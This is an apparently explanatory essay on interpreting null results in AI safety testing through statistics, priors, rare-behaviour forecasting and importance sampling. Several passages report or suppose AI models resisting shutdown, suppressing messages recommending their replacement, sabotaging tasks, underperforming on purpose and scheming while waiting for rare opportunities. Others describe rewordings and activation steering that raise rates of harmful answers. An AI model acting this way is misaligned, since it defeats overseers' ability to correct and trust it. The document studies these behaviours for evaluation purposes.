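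Language models have both kinds of minkish disposition. A model draws its words at random, so it may refuse a request that it would usually fulfil. Harmful requests can also be worded in many ways, and a model that fulfils most of them may refuse certain wordings every time. A single clean response therefore shows very little, and working out what 520 of them show requires calculations of rates and statistical power.

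Hájek also allows for dispositions that usually don't show. We might say that rattlesnakes are disposed to attack when provoked, even if most provocations don't make them attack, because we are comparing them with more docile snakes. His most extreme example, which he admits is easier to contest, is a uranium-238 atom. He suggests that it is disposed to decay at every moment, even though its chance of decaying at any given moment is zero. On this view dispositions come in degrees, and how strong one must be to count depends on context. A model that does harm once in 1,000 requests could reasonably count as disposed to do harm if its rivals do so once in a million.

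### Why "never" is the wrong claim

Taken literally, the claim that a model would never give a harmful response is almost always false, for a mathematical reason. At each step, a language model gives a score, z, to every token it might produce next (a token is a word or part of a word). A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

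T is the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours tokens with high scores. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its finitely many tokens, so it is also positive. Any text that the tokens can spell out and that fits within the length limit therefore has some chance of appearing in response to any prompt.

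A model's chance of producing an output may be far too small to matter. A program that ignores its input and picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 1 in 10^1000 chance of writing any particular 200-token set of instructions for making a bomb. Nobody would say that the program is disposed to help people make bombs, or able to.

Some sampling methods make certain outputs impossible. Top-k sampling chooses only from the k tokens with the highest scores, and nucleus sampling chooses only from the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, so every other token has a probability of zero. Computers also round extremely small numbers to zero. But truncation depends on the sampling settings, which someone may change, and a token that is excluded after one prompt may be among the most likely after another.

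A useful absence claim therefore has to be relative to a class of inputs and a threshold:

A model lacks the disposition to do M, relative to a class of inputs D and a threshold t, if its rate of M on D is below t.

The claim should also include the sampling settings and filters used. The threshold depends on what the claim is for. A rate of one in 1,000 may be tolerable for rude remarks but not for help with weapons.

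"Its rate of M on D" can mean the average rate across the class or the rate for every input in it. Suppose a class contains 1,000 equally common prompts, and a model responds harmfully to one of them half the time but never responds harmfully to the others. Its average rate is 0.05%, so it passes at a threshold of 0.1%. But anyone who knows the bad prompt will get a harmful answer within a few attempts. Showing that every prompt has a low rate takes far more testing than showing that the average is low. At 95% confidence, 299 clean responses are enough to show that the average rate is below 1%. To show the same for each of 520 prompts, a tester would need 299 clean responses to each, or 155,480 in all.

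Under this definition, a tester who reports only an upper bound is already claiming that a disposition is absent. The 520 clean responses support the claim that the model lacks a disposition to fulfil plain harmful requests at an average rate of 0.57% or more. The cautious tester and the one who treats a zero count as evidence of absence can both accept this claim, though they may still disagree about other thresholds and inputs.

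A large number of trials can make a result look general and the class of inputs easy to overlook. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, placed 23 models in 11 simulated work environments where they could do something that people would disapprove of. In ten of the environments, GPT-5 never did so in 5,309 runs. Treating these as independent trials would give an upper bound of about 0.06% on the rate of such behavior. In the eleventh, GPT-5 did so in 678 of 2,248 runs, or 30%.

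The bound was correct for the ten environments but didn't apply to the eleventh. Counting each environment as one trial gives a more realistic upper bound of 26% on the chance that another environment of the same sort would bring out the behaviour. The eleventh environment may also involve mimicking. The model was supposed to flag an incorrect automated decision while compiling a security review, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models may sometimes have failed to do this because they were confused about the task.

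### A pattern of behaviour or the state behind it

Even when people specify a class of inputs and a threshold, they can mean two different things by a disposition. They may mean the pattern of rates at which the model shows the behaviour in various conditions, or they may mean the internal state that produces this pattern, such as a goal learned in training.

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about glass. David Armstrong identified the fragility of a glass with whatever structure makes it break. Elizabeth Prior and others identified it with the more abstract property of having some such structure. Lewis deliberately leaves the matter open, but he points out that different fragile things can owe their fragility to different structures. Similarly, if researchers look inside one model and identify the state that makes it deceive people, then fail to find that state in a second model,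 the second may still deceive people because of some other state.

If a disposition is a pattern of rates across different kinds of request, the 520 clean responses measure only the rate for plain harmful requests. They don't measure the rate for requests presented as fiction or for requests made late in a long working session. Testing more plain requests would only make the first rate more precise. But on this reading the disposition consists entirely of these rates, so someone who has measured every rate that matters to them has nothing further to learn about it.

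If a disposition is an internal state, a null result is evidence about something the tester can't observe. A conclusion that the state is absent could also cover untested conditions, because a model without the state won't show the resulting behaviour in any of them. But this conclusion is also less secure, because the state may be present without showing in the test, so it depends heavily on the test's power to detect it.

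Järviniemi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical newly trained model that interferes with attempts to shut it down much less often than other models do. The model may be less inclined to preserve itself, or it may be less inclined to interfere with any process that people have set up. Both explanations predict the same result in the shutdown test, but they predict different behaviour when the threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. The researchers suggest distinguishing them by comparing cases in which interference would change the outcome with cases in which it wouldn't. A lower rate of interference in one kind of test, even a rate of zero, can't show which explanation is correct.

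Treating a disposition as a pattern of behaviour is enough for someone who knows the conditions in which they will use a model. Predicting behaviour in new conditions requires some view of what produces the pattern, and researchers have made less progress on this. Järviniemi and colleagues want researchers to infer such hidden properties, but concede that they failed to produce an explicit account of how the models make decisions.

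### Why a null result for capability depends on elicitation

Philosophers have also adapted the conditional analysis to capabilities. An old proposal about people is that someone is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. A version designed for AI models replaces trying with something that testers can look for:

A model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across examples of the task when its output is best explained as directed at that task.

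The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and any software around the model. Supporters of this account call an output directed at the task an "attempt", without claiming that models try to do things the way people do.

The word "attempt" is there to exclude coincidences. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it hasn't shown that it can add. One test is to change 23 to 24, which should change the answer to 58 if the model is adding. Another is to change only the wording, by asking for "23 plus 34", and check that the answer stays the same. An output counts as an attempt if it varies with the changes that matter to the task and not with those that don't.

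A tester who follows this account discards the outputs that aren't attempts and counts successes among the rest. When the model refuses all 520 harmful requests, it never attempts to provide what the user asked for, so the tester has zero successes out of zero attempts. The refusals are therefore hardly any evidence about capability.

Capabilities are harder to rule out than dispositions because a model has a capability if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds. To show that a model lacks a capability, a tester has to make it credible that no prompt, setting or supporting software would produce reliable success. A null result for a capability is therefore only as strong as the tester's attempts to elicit it. A claim about a disposition usually specifies the conditions it covers. For example, getting a harmful answer with a clever trick doesn't refute the claim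 that a model doesn't fulfil plain harmful requests. Elicitation matters to such a claim only if it covers the model's behaviour under pressure or attack.

This distinction also helps explain what safety training does. Many developers train models on people's judgements of their answers, which makes harmful answers much rarer. This weakens the model's disposition to attempt harmful tasks, but the model probably keeps the capability, meaning that it would still succeed if it tried. The training changes the model relatively little, a small amount of further training can undo it, and adversarial prompts can get round it.

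Perfect safety training would be a problem for the account. If no prompt could get the model to attempt a harmful task, we might want to say that it had lost the capability, but it could still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Supporters can reply that a model has a capability only if some suitable action is practically available to it, and they can measure availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as that action. Since every output has a nonzero probability, they would again need a threshold, so a capability, like a disposition, could be absent only relative to a standard.

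A model that fails on purpose is a harder case. Suppose a model can add but always gives an answer that is one too high. Its answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does, so by the test above it is attempting to add. But it fails every time, so a tester following the procedure will conclude that it can't add unless they find conditions in which it stops holding back. Supporters of the account accept that this behavioural test won't always be adequate and that testers may also have to look inside the model.

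Excluding coincidences matters less for safety than for science. Reciting memorised answers to a chemistry exam doesn't show that a model understands chemistry, but a user can still get a weapon recipe from a model that has only memorised it. The account allows for this by distinguishing a general ability from an ability in a particular setting, and people who set rules for releasing models will often care more about the latter.

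### How stable measured dispositions are

A null result in one setting is stronger evidence about other settings if models have stable dispositions. Several groups have tried to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on the model and how much on the circumstances.

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, had models judge one another's answers against written lists of values, such as one on universal kindness. The researchers didn't tell the judges which model had written an answer, or tell the answering models that their answers would be judged. They also gave each of five models five personas: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in the scores, and the underlying model for 21%. Chang and colleagues conclude that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts.

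The figures support that conclusion, but a short instruction made much more difference than the choice of model. The exact split depends on which personas and models the researchers chose. Five nearly identical personas would have accounted for less of the variation, and five more extreme ones for more. The scores measure how well a model's answers match a set of values on average, so a stable score is no evidence that rare failures are absent. A model that gave admirable answers 9,999 times in 10,000 and a terrible one the other time could still get the highest score.

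*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* reports a similar mixture of stability and sensitivity to instructions. It infers a model's position on a numerical scale for each propensity from the model's choices. To measure colour preference, for instance, it asks the model to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Each item therefore has a range of propensity levels that lead to success, and the pattern of successes and failures across about 250 items shows roughly where the model lies on the scale.

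The researchers measured 12 models on colour preference, attitude to risk, introversion, and willingness to answer beyond what they know. Without instructions to behave a certain way, the models differed considerably. Llama 3.2 scored -2.79 for risk aversion (strongly risk-seeking), while Llama 3.3 scored 0.78 (mildly cautious). The researchers then used system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, to raise or lower each propensity by various amounts. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the requested and measured levels had a correlation of at least 0.9.

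A model that appears to have no particular leaning may acquire one as soon as someone changes its instructions. Some models were exceptions, such as Nemotron, whose introversion hardly followed the instructions (a correlation of 0.12). Testers who report a null result for a propensity need to specify the system prompt, and those who want to claim more can also report how much the propensity shifts when they try to change it.

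If propensities are real features of models, information about them should help predict results on tasks designed for other purposes. The researchers tested this on six existing benchmarks. They rated how much each question depended on propensities and capabilities, then used the ratings to predict which questions a model would get right on a benchmark left out of the analysis. Adding propensities improved the predictions for 10 of the 12 models, but the average gain was only 0.019 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. This is some evidence that propensities carry over to new tasks, though on these benchmarks they added little to what capabilities already predicted.

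The AISI study is more directly about harmful behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of their environments independently across 628,653 runs. Six were strategic, meaning they affected whether misbehaving would serve a goal. These included a conflict between the model's goal and the company's, and a threat to replace the model. The other six included instructions to act independently, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material. The misbehaviour was often fairly mild, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI.

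Rates of misbehaviour varied greatly between environments, even for the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of runs in one simulated email job and in none of 1,448 runs in a variation on it. But some features changed the rate in a much more consistent direction. Giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases with a clear effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this consistency to suggest a general propensity rather than a quirk of particular models or environments. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. Whether misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference to the rate, which the researchers regard as some evidence that the models were not acting mainly for the sake of the consequences.

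These findings support the view that models have stable dispositions, meaning consistent patterns of response to circumstances, but not that they misbehave at a fixed rate across settings. An important limitation is that the researchers typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of the environments, so they changed the environments until it appeared. A scenario tuned this way may reveal a disposition that was already there, or it may just exploit the fact that people can manipulate models into many kinds of behaviour.

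Tuning can also produce false explanations. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario that threatens a model until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat didn't cause it, because the researchers have changed the exact version they selected for its high rate. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. They think their comparisons between features are sound, but that it is unclear how well the results apply to more natural settings.

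The early zeros could not have revealed the pattern that the researchers later found. Suppose that a goal conflict doubles a model's rate of misbehaviour from one in 10,000 runs to two in 10,000. If a tester does 1,000 independent runs with the conflict and 1,000 without it, there is a 74% chance that all 2,000 will show no misbehaviour. The tester would then have no sign that the conflict makes any difference.

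## How often a disposition would show itself if it were present

Two people can accept the same 520 clean responses and arithmetic but disagree about whether the model has a disposition to do harm, because they expect it to show itself at different rates. Testers seldom know the rate well enough to choose a single figure. Kaur, whose calculations use fixed rates, admits that published estimates for leading models are sparse and calls the chosen rates "defensible rather than authoritative".

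A tester who is unsure of the rate has to average the probability of a clean run over the possible rates, not the Bayes factors. Suppose the tester thinks that a model with the disposition is equally likely to have a rate of 1% or 0.01%. The probability of a clean run is 0.5% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower one, which averages to about 48%. The Bayes factor is therefore 1 divided by 0.48, or about 2.1. It is this small because a model with the lower rate would nearly always pass. Averaging the Bayes factors for the two rates, 186 and 1.05, would wrongly give about 94.

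### One clean run, two Bayes factors

Usually the tester has in mind a whole range of rates rather than two. A prior over rates gives each one a weight for how plausible it was before the test, supposing that the disposition is present. If the model would never do harm without the disposition, and the scorer makes no mistakes, then:

Bayes factor for absence = 1 / [average of (1 − p)^n over the prior]

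The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The average is then the area under the curve (1 − p)^520 between 0 and 1:

∫ (1 − p)^520 dp = 1/521

The Bayes factor is therefore 521. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model had the disposition would lower that to about 0.05%.

Another prior, called log-uniform, spreads its weight evenly over orders of magnitude, so a rate between one in 1,000 and one in 100 is as plausible as one between one in 100 and one in ten. If it runs from one in a million to one in ten, it covers five tenfold ranges, and each gets a fifth of the weight.

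| Rate if the disposition is present | Weight | Average chance of 520 clean responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 20% | 23% |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 20% | 0.04% |

The average of the last column is 60.7%, and 1 divided by 0.607 is 1.65. The tester who began at 20% is now at 13%. In symbols, the prior's density at a rate p is 1/(p ln 100,000), and the average is:

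[1 / ln 100,000] × ∫ (1 − p)^520 / p dp ≈ 0.607

The integral runs from 0.000001 to 0.1.

So the same clean run multiplies the odds of absence by 521 under the uniform prior, but by only 1.65 under the log-uniform prior. A larger test widens the gap. With 52,000 clean responses, the factors are 52,001 and 4.7.

### What could justify either prior

The uniform prior puts 90% of its weight on rates above one in ten, even though it sounds like an admission of ignorance. Anyone who uses it assumes that a model with the disposition would do harm on half of such prompts on average and would have only a 1 in 521 chance of passing this test.

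That assumption is sensible for some dispositions. A model trained to comply with any request would probably fulfil a large share of 520 plain harmful ones, so a clean run nearly rules out a total failure of the developer's safety training. The exact prior doesn't matter here as long as it favours high rates. But if a model usually refuses and only occasionally lapses, there is little reason to expect a rate near one half.

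Physicists who look for very rare events have the same problem. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* gives the example of proton decay, where a uniform prior would put most of the weight on the highest orders of magnitude, though nobody in the field believes the rate is likely to be that high. It suggests that a researcher who is indifferent between several orders of magnitude should use a log-uniform prior (proportional to 1 divided by the rate). The same reasoning suits a tester who has no idea whether a lapse would occur once in 100 prompts or once in 100,000.

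The weakness of the log-uniform prior is that someone has to choose where it stops. With the upper end still at one in ten, a lower end of one in a billion reduces the factor for 520 clean responses to 1.3, and a lower end of one in 10,000 raises it to 2.8. The lower end can't be zero, because the weights would then add up to infinity. One principled choice is the threshold below which a rate is too low to count as a disposition. If that is one in 1,000, the factor is at most 8.6. (It may be somewhat lower, since a model just below the threshold could also fail the test.)

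Priors that statisticians use as defaults can also disagree. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, considers three of them for surveys that look for signs of life on other planets. If a survey finds no signs on N planets, a uniform prior gives a factor of N + 1 in favour of the hypothesis that none of them has any. Under the Jeffreys prior, a standard default with extra weight near 0 and 1, the factor is roughly the square root of πN. Kipping designed the third prior to make every total of positive results, counting both genuine signs and natural lookalikes, equally likely in advance, and it gives a factor of the square root of N + 1.

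The Habitable Worlds Observatory, a planned space telescope, might examine about 25 planets. If it found nothing, the three factors would be 26, 8.9 and 5.1. Kipping counts a factor above 10 as strong evidence, so the empty survey would be strong evidence only under the first prior. For 520 clean responses, the three formulas give 521, 40 and 23, all well above 1.65, because none of these priors puts as much weight on very low rates as the prior behind that last figure. Kipping also points out that the uniform priors make an empty survey very improbable before any data are collected. In 100,000 simulated surveys of 25 planets, only 136 found nothing.

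Even a tester who expects a particular rate has to choose the prior carefully. According to *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024), the prior can strongly influence the conclusion when the true probability is around 1/n or smaller. In one of its examples, a researcher expects a rate of about one in 1,000 and picks a common type of prior with that average. But this prior puts about 90% of its weight on rates below one in a million, offset by a small chance of much higher rates. The resulting intervals contain the true rate only about 10% of the time, even when that rate is one in 1,000. For 520 clean responses, this prior gives a Bayes factor of 1.04, compared with 1.7 for a fixed rate of one in 1,000.

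### The next 520 prompts

The uniform prior can also make a clean run sound alarming. Suppose the disposition is present, the prior on its rate is uniform, and the first n responses are clean. The chance that the next m are clean too is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The probability of no harmful response in another 520 prompts is 521/1,041, or about 50%, so the chance of at least one is also about 50%.

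One prior can both multiply the odds of absence by 521 and leave a 50% chance of a hit next time, because the 50% applies only if the disposition is present, and the factor of 521 makes that very unlikely. The table shows both steps for a tester who starts with a 20% probability that the disposition is present.

| Prior over rates | Probability of the disposition after 520 clean responses | Chance of a hit in the next 520, if it is present | Overall chance of a hit in the next 520 |
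|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.05% | 50% | 0.02% |
| Log-uniform, 1 in a million to 1 in 10 | 13% | 10% | 1.3% |

Someone who assumes the rate cannot be exactly zero has no way to discount the 50%. Readers who see that figure quoted need to know whether the writer made this assumption.

The difference matters more over a million uses like the test prompts. If the disposition is present, at least one harmful response is very likely under either prior (99.95% for the uniform and 97% for the log-uniform). The overall chance, which allows for the disposition being absent, is about one in 2,000 with the uniform prior and 13% with the log-uniform one. A tester who wants to tell a company what to expect at that scale has to consider which prior is closer to the truth.

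### Forecasting from near misses

Measuring low rates directly partly helps answer that question. A prompt that would get a harmful answer once in 50 tries and one that would get it once in a billion can both produce a count of zero. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these low rates to predict what will happen with many more queries than a developer can test. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the behaviour when the model answers it once.

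The forecast depends on the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher when p is higher.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share of test queries that score at least that high, and fit a straight line relating the logarithm of this share to the score.
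4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score at that point back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three distributions as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line straight at high scores. They chose it partly by analogy with how language models improve in training, so the stronger evidence for it is that the line often fits.

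To illustrate the extrapolation, suppose that the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability p of one in 10,000, and the tenth worst has a probability of one in a million. Their values of −ln p are 9.2 and 13.8. The tenth worst of 1,000 queries roughly represents the worst of 100, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies the worst query's −ln p by two-thirds. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a value of 6.1, or a probability of 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 will have a value of 4.1, or 1.7%. A tester who collected one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no instances of the behavior.

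Jones and colleagues tested the method with 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote the queries. They used a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecast with the measured value. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had developed them.

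The forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives 86%, but for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test set from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

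The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so theirs tends to overestimate, which is the safer error.

In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers, rather than how often the model gave a harmful answer of any kind. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but some later query did, the forecast predicted that one would 75% of the time.

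The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so it accounts for the larger number of queries in real use but not for new kinds of queries. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for models. They also never checked a forecast for more than 500,000 queries, and a popular model may receive billions.

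A tester who has measured elicitation probabilities depends less on a prior. The average of those probabilities estimates how often the model shows the behavior on the test distribution, and it will usually be above zero even if no response in the original test showed it. The tester can compare this estimate directly with whatever threshold matters.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often harmful answers appear when someone repeats the same request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without trying to trick the models. They first collected one greedy answer to each request, which a model produces by always picking the most probable next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request and had an automated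 judge score them all.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in both the number of answers and how the model chose its words, but Angell and colleagues also found that the share of affected requests rose steadily as they sampled more answers. The second column counts a request as affected if at least one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so it doesn't measure how often answers were harmful.

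These results favour the log-uniform prior over the uniform one, at least for small models with safety training. For many requests, harmful answers were too rare to appear in a single response but common enough to appear in 10,000. Rates that low would be very unusual under a uniform prior. Models also still differ greatly after 10,000 answers. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answers to about 82% of the requests, which puts an upper bound of about 0.03% on the rate of harmful answers for each of those requests taken separately.

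### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests requires more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, sample from it, and correct for the difference between the two versions.

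Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe version does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge considers x harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimated rate from k answers x₁ to x_k, all from the unsafe version, is:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q reduces the weight of answers that the unsafe version gives more often than the original model does. Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries, the unsafe version does so half the time, and all harmful answers are over-represented by the same factor. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful, so their weights will add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. A tester who took 500 samples from the original model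 instead would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful answers.

To make the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They found the direction in that activity that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones and partly removed it, which made the model less likely to refuse. The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could, or the estimate will leave some out. It also shouldn't differ too much from the original, or a few answers with enormous weights will dominate the estimate. So they blended the two models, or let the unsafe version write only the beginning of an answer, and chose the settings by testing them on 10% of the requests.

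The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The technique also worked for flattery and made-up facts, which the researchers tested with 20 leading but harmless questions for each.

The comparison with ordinary sampling can't confirm the lowest estimates. At a true rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers would contain about one hit, which is too few to check an estimate accurately. Angell and colleagues also left out of the comparison any requests for which sampling produced no hits. Some of their estimates are far below one in 10,000, including one of about five in a trillion, and nobody has checked those by ordinary sampling.

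The technique also requires access to the model's weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate small probabilities in stages, without that access. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, make variations on them that are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, three stages reach responses that occur once in 1,000 prompts. They tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 responses for an estimate. The prompts were tokens picked by a mathematical procedure, not questions from real users, and the probabilities varied a lot with the distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour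 occurs in use.

### The effect of rewording

A precise rate for one wording may still be a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. (It refused to reword the other four.) The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, rewording raised Phi-4's probability from about one in a million to 19%.

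They checked this on 100 of the requests by sampling 100 ordinary answers to each request's original wording and 100 to its wording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The comparison is between one original wording and the worst of 25 others. It shows that rates vary greatly between wordings that a person would consider equivalent. It doesn't show that rewording tends to increase harm, because the worst of 25 others would usually be worse than the original even if the original were typical. Someone who tests one wording 10,000 times therefore learns much more about that wording than about the request.

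Risk estimates for many wordings can still help predict the highest risk among other wordings. Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set and the rest to a simulated deployment. If F is the share of test queries with a risk no higher than some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is 1 − F^n. This formula matched the simulated deployment well. But they split the rewordings rather than the requests, so most requests probably appeared in both sets. Predicting the risk of a new request would be harder.

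### When the judge sees 10,000 answers

Repeated sampling gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never answers a certain request harmfully, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, which would be very good for an automated judge. The chance of at least one false flag in 10,000 answers is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

A model that never did harm would thus appear to have given harmful answers to nearly two-thirds of the requests, about the same share as Qwen2.5-7B.

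Angell and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges make mistakes. Their judge, a small model that the StrongREJECT team trained to score answers, gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted only scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. This should exclude many borderline answers, but they do not report measuring how often the judge wrongly gives such a score or having people check the flagged answers.

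The paper's results limit how often the judge could have wrongly flagged answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged at least one answer to 17.9% of the requests. Even if all of those flags were wrong, a uniform error rate of about two in 100,000 answers would account for them. If the judge had the same error rate on Llama-3.1-8B, about 68% of the requests would still have had a genuinely harmful answer, instead of 74%, so the main finding would hold.

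The judge's error rate may differ between models, though, because some may refuse at greater length than others, and long refusals could be harder to classify. A person could largely settle the question by reading one flagged answer for each affected request, or about 232 answers for Llama-3.1-8B and 56 for Olmo-3-7B. If an answer was a false alarm, the reader would move on to the next one flagged for that request.

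The agreement between importance sampling and ordinary sampling is also some evidence that most of the hits in ordinary sampling weren't random errors on refusals. The unsafe version would seldom reproduce such errors, because it refuses less often and the researchers took fewer samples from it. Its estimates would then usually be too low. The estimates mostly weren't too low, which suggests that the judge was responding to something the unsafe version also wrote. That could still include answers that sound helpful but contain nothing of use, since both versions could write those.

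A false alarm on a refusal can greatly inflate an importance sampling estimate. In the earlier example, a refusal has a weight of about 2, while a harmful answer has a weight of 0.0002. One wrongly flagged refusal among 500 samples would add 0.004 to the estimate, which is 40 times the true rate.

Eshra and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing behaviours that a computer can measure exactly, namely very long responses and endless repetition. Most behaviours that safety testers care about are harder to score.

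### From harmful answers to deliberate misconduct

For several reasons, the rates measured for harmful answers may not be a good prior for the rate of deliberate misconduct, such as sabotage or attempts to avoid being shut down.

Whether a model gives a harmful answer to a plain request often seems to be a matter of chance. The model usually refuses, but it occasionally starts with a few unusual words and continues into a harmful answer, so repeating the request can reveal the behaviour. Misconduct may depend much more on the situation. Suppose a model commits sabotage whenever a task has a certain feature, found in one task in 100,000, and never otherwise. A set of 1,000 test tasks has a 99% chance of missing the feature. Sampling 10,000 responses to each task doesn't help, because it adds no new tasks. The ten highest elicitation probabilities would give no warning either, because the probability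 of sabotage is zero on every task without the feature. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the most extreme behaviour.

AISI's tests in 11 simulated workplaces suggest that a model's misconduct can vary sharply between settings. GPT-5 did nothing wrong in thousands of runs across ten of the workplaces but misbehaved in 30% of runs in the other. Extrapolating smoothly from the results in those ten would not have predicted the 30% rate.

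Misconduct may also take many steps. If a sabotage plan needed ten lapses, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the model would complete it once in ten billion attempts, but if a single decision with the same chance governed all ten steps, it would complete the plan once in ten. We can't tell from how often a model slips in single answers which case is closer to the truth. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that don't write out their reasoning, although they explain how their formula could extend to longer interactions.

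Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on choices that resemble misconduct. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in different jobs and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, preserving itself and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The case most like a null result is when no system prompt in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not. In that case the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. They caution that a model's choice on such a question might not match what it does when it is free to act.

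What people conclude from a clean record therefore depends heavily on how they expect a scheming model to behave. Some expect it to be clumsy or impulsive and to misbehave at many of its opportunities, which is close to the assumption behind the uniform prior. Others expect it to wait for a rare opportunity with a good chance of success, and for them even the log-uniform prior may put too much weight on high rates.

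Importance sampling could narrow the disagreement if researchers had a suitable unsafe model to sample from. For harmful answers, they can make one by weakening the original model's refusals, then check that it gives the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. For scheming, they would need a version that misbehaves as the original would if it had the disposition, and nobody knows how it would misbehave. If their version schemed differently, the estimate would probably be too low, and the samples might not show the error.

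## How public summaries overstate null results

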